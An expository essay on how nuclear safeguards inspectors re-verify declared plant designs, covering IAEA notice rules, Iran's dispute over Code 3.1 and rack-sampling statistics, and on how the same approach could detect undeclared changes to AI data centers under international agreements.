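# Detecting undeclared changes to declared nuclear facilities and data centers by re-verifying their design

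## Declared facilities, design information and the parts of an AI data center

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, checks that states use nuclear material and plants only as they have promised. A state that accepts safeguards tells the agency which plants it has, what they are for and how they are laid out. Inspectors then visit to check whether the declaration is true.

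Inspectors also have to return, because a plant can change after its owner has declared it accurately. A few years after opening, the owner may add a pipe, a room or a row of machines that changes what the plant can do. Data centers that train AI would raise the same problem if states ever agreed to declare them. An owner could report a certain number of AI chips, pass the first inspection and install more the following month.

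The IAEA's safeguards system is large, but its inspectors are absent from an ordinary site on most days of the year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of between two and three per location. Some sites get far more attention than that, and plants that handle a lot of plutonium may have inspectors present almost continuously.

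### Counting material and checking the plant

Most states with safeguards have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the country. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists three objectives for inspectors in these states: to detect the diversion of declared material, the undeclared production or processing of material at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state.

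Nuclear material accountancy, the counting and measuring of uranium, plutonium and thorium, serves the first objective. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares it to auditing a bank, because the inspector checks the plant's records against the state's reports and then confirms that the material is there.

Such an audit can find no discrepancy even while someone misuses the plant. The glossary's example is a reactor whose operator secretly inserts undeclared uranium, lets the reactor turn some of it into plutonium and takes it out again. Neither the uranium nor the plutonium was entered in the books, so the books still balance. To catch this, inspectors need to know what the plant is physically able to do and whether that has changed. According to the IAEA's design guide for enrichment plants, checking a plant's design contributes significantly to the second objective.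 Inspectors walk through the building with detailed plans and look for features that are not on the drawings and might allow undeclared production.

The two kinds of check also differ in how an inspector recognizes a problem. Inspectors can measure a shortfall of nuclear material in kilograms and compare it with the known error of their instruments and with the agency's "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kg. A design change such as an unexpected doorway has no comparable measure, so someone has to judge whether it matters.

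### From the first declaration to the return visit

A declared facility is one whose owner has reported its existence, purpose and design to an inspectorate, the body that checks declarations. For nuclear plants, the inspectorate is the IAEA, and owners report to it through a national authority.

What the owner reports is design information. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, sort it under four heads:

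- the plant's general character, purpose, capacity and location
- its layout, and the form, location and flow of the nuclear material inside it
- the features that bear on accounting for the material, containing it and watching it
- the procedures for accounting and control

The state enters all this on a standard form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ), and has to update the form when it plans a relevant change.

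Design information examination (DIE) is desk work in which inspectors study the questionnaire and its drawings to see whether they have enough information to plan safeguards for that plant. During the examination, they list the essential equipment, meaning the items the plant needs in order to do what its owner says it does, or what an inspector might suspect it of doing.

Inspectors carry out design information verification (DIV) on site, and an initial DIV confirms that a new plant as built matches the documents. Durst and colleagues, whose workshop at Idaho National Laboratory included many former IAEA inspectors, say the main aim of DIV is to verify that a plant is built and operated as declared and that nobody has modified it without notice. Inspectors can only check for such modifications by returning to the plant. Re-verification repeats DIV later in the plant's life, and the glossary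 treats it as part of DIV, which inspectors perform "periodically on existing facilities".

Durst and colleagues report that re-verification usually happens during the yearly visit when inspectors check the plant's whole stock of nuclear material. Bean, Metcalf and Durst (2009), in *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards*, add that an updated questionnaire or a move to the next phase of the plant's life may call for a separate visit. Yearly checks are slow compared with how quickly an operator can change the plant. Durst and colleagues warn that an operator can expand processing or storage capacity "sometimes at very short notice".

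Re-verification is meant to detect undeclared modifications, which are relevant changes made without the notice that the agreement requires. The change itself may be legal. For example, an extra storage bay is an undeclared modification if the agency first learns of it when an inspector finds it, even if the agency would have accepted it without objection.

The glossary divides a plant's life into six phases, and the work shifts as the plant moves through them.

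| Phase | What the state or operator does | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Sends preliminary design information once it decides to build | Begin the DIE |
| Under construction | Adds detail as the design firms up | Visit, photograph the work, compare it with the plans |
| In operation | Updates the DIQ when it plans relevant changes | Re-verify, usually yearly; maintain seals and cameras |
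| Shut-down | Stops the plant but leaves nuclear material in it | Go on re-verifying, since the plant could restart quickly |
| Closed-down | Has stopped for good and removed the material | Check the structures and equipment that remain |
| Decommissioned | Has removed or disabled the essential equipment | Confirm this, after which the right to DIV ends |

The fifth row shows that design checking does not depend on accountancy. A closed-down plant has no material left to count, but the agency keeps its right to inspect the design because the equipment could still be used.

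A baseline is the verified record of a facility against which inspectors compare later observations. It may consist of confirmed drawings, photographs and measurements, and at a few plants it includes laser scans. The glossary uses the word more narrowly, for traces of nuclear material. Its "baseline environmental signature" comes from samples taken at a site and serves as the reference for later samples. A baseline of walls and pipes works the same way, and both kinds omit whatever the first inspection missed. If inspectors missed a hidden room, every later comparison will correctly show no change.

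Continuity of knowledge is unbroken assurance, from seals, cameras or the presence of inspectors, that something inspectors verified earlier has not changed. A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. Some seals record every opening electronically. Others have no electronics, and inspectors check them on site or send them to a laboratory. If a seal is intact, inspectors may not need to measure the contents again. If it is broken, they do. Seals can also break by accident, and according to the glossary, a broken seal does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material.

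A baseline and a return visit each record the facility at a single moment. If the operator makes a change after the first and reverses it before the second, the two may match. Of these tools, only continuity of knowledge covers the time in between.

### Inside an AI data center

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data center, most of the computing is done by accelerators, which are chips designed for the huge numbers of multiplications that neural networks require. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Accelerators are installed in servers, which are complete computers. A typical AI server has four or eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers are mounted in racks, which are steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. The racks stand in rows in a hall, and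 one site may have several halls.

Electricity reaches the site from the grid at high voltage. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear (very large circuit breakers) divides the supply among the halls. Further transformers lower it to a few hundred volts. If the grid supply fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start. Overhead bars or cables take the power along the rows, and a unit in each rack converts it to the direct current that servers use. Each piece of equipment has a rating, the maximum load it can safely carry. Adding racks therefore eventually requires more equipment upstream, unless the owner built in spare capacity at the start, as owners often do for good commercial reasons.

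Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Moving air can cool a lightly loaded rack. At 100 kilowatts (kW) or more per rack, operators pump liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. A heat exchanger, usually called a coolant distribution unit, transfers heat from the warm liquid to a separate water loop, which carries it outdoors to chillers, cooling towers or fan-driven radiators. The standard measure of a hall's size is its IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment uses. The grid connection must also supply the cooling and the losses, so it is always larger than the IT load.

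The network is the part newcomers most easily overlook. To train one model on many accelerators, the operator splits the work among them, and they must repeatedly exchange partial results during the run. Inside a modern AI rack, short, very fast links, mostly copper, join the accelerators so tightly that software can treat them almost as one large processor. The scale-out network connects accelerators in different racks, mainly over optical fiber and through layers of switches. It typically carries roughly a tenth as much data per accelerator as the links inside the rack, or less, but that is still fast enough for training. Without this network, a hall of 160 racks would be 160 separate machines. Each could run finished models or train small ones, but none could train a very large model in reasonable time.

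An operator can therefore add training capacity without buying more chips. Two halls that each fall under some agreed limit may together exceed it once enough fiber connects them. Links between neighboring buildings at nuclear plants are a rough parallel, and inspectors look for those too, but a fiber is much thinner than a process pipe and carries no radioactive material.

### Why states might declare data centers

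In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from the dangers that advanced AI could pose to everyone, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escaping human control. Even rival states might want common rules against these dangers, but a state that restrains itself alone risks falling behind, so each will want evidence that the others are complying. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers the training of the most advanced models and excludes smaller users. A rule might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or require certain tests before wide release. A blunter agreement could limit, or just count, the training capacity at each declared site.

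Rules of either sort depend on knowing what hardware is there. In one method that Baker and colleagues discuss, the verifier adds up the computing that the operator has reported and compares the sum with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. If the building contains undeclared racks that no sensor covers, the two totals can match while a good deal of computing goes unreported, just as a nuclear plant's books can balance while the plant makes undeclared plutonium. Re-verifying the building would guard against that, but it would not detect a data center that a state had hidden altogether. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centers as a separate problem, and the third safeguards objective covers the nuclear counterpart.

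As of late 2026, no agreement in force appears to require inspectors to check a data center's physical design against its declaration, and the inspectorate that would do this is hypothetical. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification that states could use, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programs and national intelligence, but caution that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested. Repeat checks of the building are not one of the six, although the layers that attach devices to chips need someone to confirm that no chips have been left out.

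### An example building

Suppose that an owner has declared one hall with an IT load of 20 megawatts (MW). It contains 160 racks. Each rack draws 125 kW and holds 72 accelerators. The declaration is consistent with itself:

- 160 racks × 125 kW = 20,000 kW = 20 MW
- 160 racks × 72 accelerators = 11,520 accelerators

Dividing the power by the number of accelerators gives about 1.7 kW per accelerator, including its share of the ordinary processors, switches and power conversion in its rack. The hall is invented, but its racks are realistic. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, puts 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack and draws roughly 120 kW. The round numbers leave out the storage and central network switches that a real hall would also have to power.

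The example building, with 11,520 accelerators, is well within the range that Baker and colleagues have in mind. One undeclared rack would add 72 accelerators and 125 kW, about 0.6 percent of the declared total. Fourteen racks would add 1,008 accelerators and 1.75 MW, close to 9 percent. Nobody has yet set a significant quantity for accelerators, so the parties to an agreement would have to decide where between those two cases an inspectorate should start to worry.

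## Deciding what must be declared and when

Most states must report a nuclear plant's design, and any changes to it, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state signs its own agreement, but the wording stays close to the IAEA's model text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. In Iran's agreement, discussed below, the key articles have the same numbers as the model's paragraphs.

### The duty in the model agreement

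Paragraph 42 requires a state to supply design information on a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. It leaves the exact deadline to the subsidiary arrangements, a more detailed document that the agency and the state negotiate alongside the agreement. Paragraph 43 lists what the design information must cover, under four headings that Durst and colleagues repeat. The list is fairly general and does not require every drawing.

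Under paragraph 45, if a modification is "relevant for safeguards purposes", the state must send the agency the new design information early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures. For example, if an operator plans a new storage bay, the agency may need time to move a camera. The state does not need the agency's consent to make the change.

The paragraph defines neither "relevant" nor "sufficiently in advance", but paragraph 46 helps with "relevant". Under paragraph 46, the agency uses design information to decide where to measure material, when the operator should take stock, and where to put seals and cameras. A sensible reading is that a modification is relevant if it could change one of those decisions. That would include a new door in a storage room but not new paint in a corridor.

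Under paragraph 47, the agency re-examines the design information when operating conditions change, when safeguards technology develops, or when experience suggests a better way to verify. The last two can happen without any change to the plant. Paragraph 48 allows the agency to send inspectors, in cooperation with the state, to verify the information on site. It sets no timetable and no limit on the number of visits. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) calls this a continuous right that does not depend on the stage of construction or on whether the plant holds any nuclear material.

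That right applies only to information the state has already provided. Inspectors cannot verify a design until the state submits it, so the submission deadline also determines when verification can begin.

### From 180 days' notice to the day of the decision

Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements originally required design information on a new plant "normally not later than 180 days" before the plant was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. A large nuclear plant takes years to build, so by then the builders have poured the concrete and run the pipes through it.

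Late notice caused two problems. The first was cost. Cameras need sight lines, power and cabling, and measuring instruments need access to the right pipes. These are cheap to include in a design but expensive to add to a finished building, especially one with thick shielding walls. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025) still gives avoiding costly retrofits as a main reason for designers to consider safeguards early.

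The other problem was that inspectors without access during construction could no longer see everything, since a pipe that is visible at that stage may be inside a wall a month later. The Legal Adviser warned in 2009 that this lack of access made it harder to ensure that nobody had built "diversion pathways" into a plant.

In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, the agency's Board of Governors moved the deadline. Its decision, quoted by Durst and colleagues, called on states to send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, authorize its construction or modify an existing one. This rule is known as modified Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), fuller information must follow as the project moves through definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning.

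The Board could only call on states to do this. Each state had to accept the new code in its own subsidiary arrangements. In 2009 the Legal Adviser counted more than 60 states that had very little nuclear material and were not yet bound by similar provisions.

### Iran's dispute with the agency

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in a February 2003 letter. Four years later, the UN Security Council imposed further sanctions over Iran's nuclear program, and the next day a government spokesman announced on television that the cabinet had suspended the code, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. Iran told the IAEA it would return to the 180-day rule.

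The agency's answer rests on Article 39 of Iran's agreement, under which the two sides may change the subsidiary arrangements "by agreement". James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), quotes the agency's further point that the agreement contains no mechanism for suspending the arrangements. Acton argued that Iran had therefore broken the code with the enrichment plant it had just revealed near Qom, whether it began the plant before March 2007, when it still accepted the code, or later, because it could not drop the code on its own.

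Iran has given two defenses for suspending the code. In the IAEA's *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014), it said that it had accepted the code voluntarily in 2003 and suspended it in response to Security Council resolutions it called illegal. Iran resumed applying the code under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, then stopped again in February 2021. In a note published as IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), it argued that the code was one of the deal's voluntary transparency measures. Because the United States had left the deal in 2018, Iran said, it was entitled to follow only its safeguards agreement. It also said that it had still given the agency general information about planned plants.

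The second argument seems weak insofar as Iran's duty dates from 2003, twelve years before the deal. It works only if the 2003 letter created no binding duty, and lawyers have disagreed about that. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarizes an exchange in which Acton treated subsidiary arrangements as contracts, while the law professor Dan Joyner concluded that they may have no legal force. The wording of Article 39 favors Acton, because a provision for changing the arrangements by agreement would have little purpose if either side could ignore them.

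The IAEA's Legal Adviser found Iran's conduct inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements, but thought it "difficult to conclude" that following the old 180-day rule in itself breached the safeguards agreement. Article 42 of the agreement is broadly worded, and the agency had accepted the old rule as satisfying it for some 22 years. The Adviser was firmer about Iran's refusal to let inspectors verify the design of its unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran argued that such an early visit was unjustified under the old code. The Adviser replied that Code 3.1 governs when a state submits information and has no bearing on when inspectors may check it, so the refusal was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

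The IAEA Board of Governors (2024) has since called the code a legal obligation that Iran cannot suspend unilaterally, and neither side has changed its position. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, Iran was still the only one not applying the code.

The most serious current case is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design documents in Tehran if inspectors could not visit the site. By November it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran said that month that talks on monitoring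 could not proceed under the threat of attack, but it reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports.

War explains much of this delay. But if Iran had declared the plant when it decided to build it, the agency would probably have had the drawings, or at least a location, well before the bombing began. Ordinary design checks continue where Iran allows them. In early June 2026, inspectors verified the design of the Bushehr power plant and examined updated questionnaires for its three units.

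Anyone drafting a duty to give notice for data centers could take two lessons from the dispute. The deadline for notice should be in the main agreement, where a party cannot treat it as optional, and the right to visit should not depend on whether the operator has given notice.

### What proposals for AI agreements provide

The existing proposals pay much more attention to chips, and what operators do with them, than to changes in a building.

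Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their computing activity, preferably through technology that protects the operators' secrets. A description of the hall would only supplement this declaration.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to nuclear practice. In their low-tech option, operators report their chips, and international inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. This is roughly the problem of diversion in nuclear safeguards. To address the separate problem of someone bringing in extra chips, Scher and Thiergart rely on tracking chips through the supply chain from the factories onward.

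They also discuss limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that, for example, 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. If an agreement set such a limit, the network layout would become part of the design information, and adding a single fiber could be a relevant modification.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022. One rack from the example building, with 72 accelerators, would be more than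 four times the limit even if each accelerator were no faster than an H100. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, and mandatory reporting would help to find chips kept elsewhere. Advance notice matters less when inspectors are always present, but they would still need to know which deliveries to expect.

In the most recent of these proposals, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and recommended a new inspectorate with a global monitoring network as its first layer. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data showed an anomaly or a state requested a visit. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection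 automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

Their scheme does not include a duty to give notice of design changes, and I think it would work better with one. An anomaly is a departure from what the inspectorate expects. Without notice, a legitimate expansion that raises a data center's power use by 10 percent looks the same from outside as a secret one, so the inspectorate has to investigate both.

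### Conditions on exported chips

A government that controls chip sales can also attach conditions to them. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and suggest that checking how buyers use the chips could replace some of these restrictions.

The United States has already borrowed part of the safeguards approach for its chip export licensing. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened its "validated end-user" program to foreign data centers, allowing approved operators to import chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, operators had to describe their security, network and customers, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. It is less clear whether they had to give notice before altering the building. The department issued a broader rule on chip exports in January 2025, then announced in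 May that it would rescind that rule. It is uncertain how far the 2024 program still operates in late 2026.

### A clause for the example building

Draft British safeguards regulations offer a useful model for deciding which changes an operator must report in advance. The UK government (2026) proposes special rules for a "repurposed facility", meaning one where a change affects the purpose or type of the plant, the category of nuclear material, the design capacity or the maximum inventory. The operator would send preliminary information as soon as it decides on the change, and the final design at least 200 days before the repurposing starts. The draft defines these changes by their effect on the plant, so it does not need to list individual components such as pumps and valves.

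For a data center, the equivalents of capacity and inventory are the hall's computing power, its number of accelerators, its electricity and cooling supply, and its connections to other halls. A notice period of 200 days would suit a new substation but would not work for racks, which an operator can install in days.

The moment of decision also needs a firmer definition. The IAEA's Legal Adviser relied on Iranian officials' public statements to argue that Iran had decided to build a power plant at Darkhovin. A company that wants ten more racks may not announce it, but it does have to order them, so the record of the order could be used to date the decision.

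Suppose that the declaration for the example building also lists one grid feed and a small stock of spare servers. A model clause might then read as follows, with the time limits as placeholders:

1. The operator shall notify the inspectorate before it brings accelerators onto the site beyond the declared 11,520 and the agreed spares, increases the hall's total computing power, adds or enlarges a power feed or cooling plant, or connects the hall's accelerators to accelerators elsewhere.
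2. The operator shall give this notice when it decides on the change or places the first order for it, whichever is earlier, and at least 60 days before delivery or work begins.
3. Each month, the operator shall report the serial number of every accelerator that it has installed or removed, and where the removed ones went.
4. Other maintenance requires no notice or report. In an emergency, the operator may make any repair at once, but shall report it within two days.
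5. The inspectorate may verify the hall against the declaration at any time, whether or not the operator has given notice of a change.
6. These terms remain in force until both parties agree in writing to replace them.

The emergency rule has a nuclear precedent. Paragraph 68 of the IAEA's model agreement requires a special report "without delay" if a plant's containment changes unexpectedly and someone could remove material as a result. The last two items respond to Iran's arguments about Arak and about suspension.

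In the first case, a server with four accelerators fails and the operator replaces it with an identical spare. The hall still has 11,520 accelerators in its racks and the same computing power, so the operator only needs to include the change in the monthly report. The report must also cover the old server, because a technician might repair it and use it in another building. If the replacement has faster chips, the hall's computing power rises and the operator needs to give notice, even though the number of accelerators is the same.

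Ten additional racks would add 720 accelerators, an increase of 6.25 percent, and the operator would have to give notice when it ordered them. At full power, they would raise the IT load from 20 MW to 21.25 MW. But the operator could keep the total at 20 MW by running all 170 racks at about 118 kW each instead of 125 kW. A duty to report only increases in power would not cover this, so the clause has a separate requirement for accelerators. It also makes no exception for small additions. The parties might well want one to reduce paperwork, but they should then measure additions against the last verified total. Otherwise, the operator could add the ten racks one at a time and never have to give notice.

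Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusing to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. The parties could treat a failure to give notice the same way, so the inspectorate would not have to prove that the operator meant to train a forbidden model.

The second grid feed is the hardest of the three changes to judge. It adds no accelerators, and the owner may only want a backup. However, if each feed can carry the whole site, the two together could supply a second hall of the same size. The clause therefore requires notice whatever the owner's motive. Giving notice should be little trouble for the owner, since a new grid connection usually takes many months to arrange and involves the utility from the start. The notice gives the inspectorate time to install a meter before the feed goes live, much as notice under paragraph 45 gives the IAEA time to adjust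 its procedures at a nuclear plant.

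## Choosing which features to check and how many

Inspectors do not have time to check everything at a declared plant, so they have to choose what to look at on site. Bean and colleagues cite 949 nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection in 2007 and about 250 designated inspectors, or nearly four facilities per inspector. One large plant can contain hundreds of tanks.

### Seven things to verify

Bean and colleagues list seven things that inspectors need to verify at a nuclear plant and give a reason for each. Each of the seven has a rough counterpart in a data center.

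| What inspectors verify | Why | Data-center counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Name and location | To confirm that this is the declared plant | Owner and address |
| External dimensions and manner of construction | To gauge the plant's size and capacity | Outer dimensions of the hall |
| Size of the main process areas, and absence of undeclared process space, including basements and pipe trenches | To estimate capacity and look for hidden or connected areas | Floor space for racks, and absence of a second computer room |
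| Size, number and arrangement of essential equipment, vessels and pipes | To confirm capacity and find good places to measure material | Racks, switches, power and cooling equipment |
| Path of the nuclear material, with its entrances, exits and measurement points | To find routes by which someone could divert material | Route of accelerators from the loading dock to the rack and out again |
| Stocks of material, storage areas, and features for containing and watching them | To decide how to count and guard the stock | Spare servers and the room that holds them |
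| Safeguards instruments of the operator and the inspectors | To check that measurements are accurate and the data secure | Power meters and cameras |

Inspectors do much of this by comparing the building with its drawings, using tape measures, laser distance meters and satellite positioning. Undeclared space is harder to find because a hidden room will not be on the drawings, so inspectors have to infer it from other evidence. For example, if a building is 60 meters long outside but its rooms and walls add up to only 55 meters, they need to find out what is in the other five.

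The list includes the instruments, even though they produce nothing, because a change near an instrument can make its readings misleading. For example, if an operator adds a branch to a power line just upstream of the inspectorate's meter, the meter still works but no longer measures all the power that enters the building.

### The list of essential equipment

Seven headings still cover a great deal of equipment, and much of what changes at a plant is irrelevant to safeguards. Bean and colleagues say that one of the greatest needs is a way to pick out the relevant changes, so that inspectors do not waste effort on the others. They also found that the work relied heavily on each inspector's knowledge and experience, which are lost when the inspector leaves.

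The IAEA draws up a list of essential equipment for each plant, which helps with both problems. According to the agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022), the list identifies the items that may influence the plant's operational status, function, capabilities and inventory. At a plant that dissolves spent fuel, the list would include a dissolver tank but not the office lighting.

The agency decides what goes on the list, but it needs help from people who know the plant. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) suggests that designers can help identify the equipment, and warns that the list differs from the plant's list of equipment essential for safety. For example, a fire pump might be vital for safety but irrelevant to how much plutonium the plant can produce. The guide describes using the list to decide when a plant counts as decommissioned, which is a narrower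 use than the glossary's definition might suggest.

The European Commission runs a second safeguards system in the European Union under the Euratom treaty. That system makes the list a legal requirement for reactors, fuel plants and any other site with more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, which is 1 kg of plutonium or 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission sets the list in a formal decision addressed to the operator, after closely consulting the operator and the state. Its inspectors must send their first observations, including any on essential equipment, within six months of receiving the operator's declaration. The regulation replaced one from 2005 that, according to the European Commission (2025), had gradually become less effective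 as technology and the nuclear sector changed.

The Euratom rules also sort changes by importance. An operator must declare a significant change to a plant's purpose, type or layout as soon as it decides on the change, and at least 20 days before work starts. The rules specifically mention changes to the access routes to nuclear material. The operator must declare most other changes to the declared design within 30 days after the work is finished. The decision that contains the equipment list also specifies which changes need advance notice at that plant, so the Commission can make the equipment list and the advance-notice requirements consistent.

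In both systems the inspectorate makes the final decision about what is on the list, which is sensible, since an operator planning to misuse a piece of equipment would have a reason to leave it off. However, the list covers only existing equipment, so inspectors who checked only listed items would miss a tank installed later. When they find something new, they should apply the glossary's test of whether it could affect what the plant can do.

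For the example building, the list would probably include the racks and their accelerators, the switches and fibers of the scale-out network, the grid feed, the transformers and switchgear, and the cooling plant. It could leave out the lights, the fire alarms and the office computers. Backup generators are a borderline case because they normally add no computing capacity, but an operator could use them to power undeclared racks without drawing more power from the grid. An inspectorate would therefore be wise to include them.

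### Setting priorities at Rokkasho

Even a good list may be too long to check in full. The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan was the largest task of this kind the IAEA had faced. It was designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, eight times as much as Japan's earlier plant at Tokai. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, report that the agency found it impossible to verify every relevant design feature. It ranked the features by importance and set the share it checked accordingly, from 100 percent down to "a low random level".

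Inspectors had to do some of this work before the plant started running, because much of the equipment stands in cells, thick-walled rooms that become too radioactive to enter once it runs. They rechecked a random selection of this equipment just before the builders permanently closed the cells. They also traced and documented the critical pipe runs, and recorded the verified design digitally with a laser scanner.

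The plant's tanks and other vessels show how the ranking worked. The operator had to calibrate hundreds of them, which meant adding known amounts of liquid step by step and noting the instrument reading at each step. Once that is done, a reading tells the operator how much liquid is in the vessel. A false calibration could make a tank of plutonium solution seem emptier than it is, so the agency had good reason to take part. After reviewing the design, it decided that slightly fewer than 100 vessels were relevant to safeguards, and it divided those into three groups:

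- For the less important vessels, the agency took the operator's data and worked out its own calibration equations.
- For the more important ones, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently.
- For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

The least thorough of these checks would catch an arithmetic mistake by the operator but probably not invented readings. That risk is reasonable only for a vessel that matters little, so the vessels have to be ranked correctly. Ehinger and Johnson call the work "cumbersome, slow, and resource intensive" even with the shorter list.

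A fault in the input accountability tank, where the plant makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel, shows why the most important items deserved close attention. Sheaths around the tank's measuring tubes were trapping air bubbles and distorting the pressure readings. This emerged only during commissioning, even though the Japanese had already built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

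Repeating the calibrations will also be difficult. Technicians did many of the original ones from inside cells that nobody can now enter. They will have to add the liquid from outside, in some cases through different pipes, so a small difference in results may come from the new method rather than from a change to the tank. Ehinger and Johnson recommend permanent calibration equipment that would work the same way each time.

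A data center has no radioactive cells, so inspectors can postpone a low-priority check without losing the chance to make it. They could still prioritize their checks, as the agency did at Rokkasho. The example building has one grid feed, a limited number of fiber entry points and 160 racks, and inspectors could check the feed and entry points and count the racks on every visit. Opening the racks takes much longer, so a random sample makes more sense for that.

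### How many racks to open

Suppose the operator has secretly refitted 8 of the 160 racks with accelerators twice as fast as the declared ones. An inspector who counts everything will still find 160 racks and 11,520 accelerators. But the hall's computing power has grown by the equivalent of 8 × 72 = 576 declared accelerators, or 5 percent.

The inspector opens racks at random. The chance that the first one is unaltered is 152/160, or 95 percent. If it is, 151 of the remaining 159 racks are unaltered, so the chance of missing again is 151/159, and so on. In general, if there are N racks, of which r are altered, and the inspector checks n, the chance of missing every altered rack is a product of n fractions:

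(N − r)/N × (N − r − 1)/(N − 1) × (N − r − 2)/(N − 2) × …

In the example building, this chance is still 59 percent after ten racks, 5.3 percent after 48, and just under 5 percent after 49. The inspector therefore has to open 49 racks to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one of the eight.

There is a quicker way to get nearly the same answer. Any one altered rack escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all r of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the acceptable chance of a miss, and solving for n gives:

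n = N × (1 − b^(1/r))

With b = 0.05, the formula gives 160 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) = 49.97, which rounds up to 50. The result is slightly too high because the formula treats the escapes as independent. When one altered rack escapes, the same number of checks is spread over fewer racks, so the next altered rack is a little more likely to be caught. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items of nuclear material to verify.

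The sample grows quickly when fewer racks are altered:

| Altered racks | Share of the hall | Racks to open for 95 percent confidence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 percent | 49 | 50 |
| 4 | 2.5 percent | 84 | 85 |
| 2 | 1.25 percent | 124 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.6 percent | 152 | 152 |

An inspector has to open almost every rack to find a single altered one. Sampling works well only when a change affects many racks, so the parties first have to decide how small a change matters. The IAEA calculates r, the number of items that would have to be altered to reach that threshold, by dividing the amount of material it wants to be able to detect by the average amount in each item and rounding up. If an agreement set its threshold at the equivalent of 576 accelerators, and the fastest available chips could add the equivalent of 72 per rack, r would be 8. If they could add only 36 per rack,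 r would be 16, and the formula would call for a sample of just 28 racks.

The number of checks needed also depends heavily on whether the threshold is a fixed amount or a share of the site. In a hall with 1,600 racks, the inspector would have to open about 500 to find one of 8 altered racks, but only 59 if the operator had altered 80 racks, or 5 percent of the hall. Nuclear inspectors face the harder case, a fixed threshold, because 8 kg of plutonium is a significant quantity however large the plant is.

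The agency does not always aim for 95 percent. Its glossary lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as the common low, medium and high levels for random verification. With 8 altered racks, the formula gives samples of 5, 14 and 41 racks. If Ehinger and Johnson use "low random level" in the same sense, checks of the least important features at Rokkasho had about a one-in-five chance of finding a defect large enough to matter. That may be enough for some purposes, because even a one-in-five chance of detection might deter an operator with a lot to lose.

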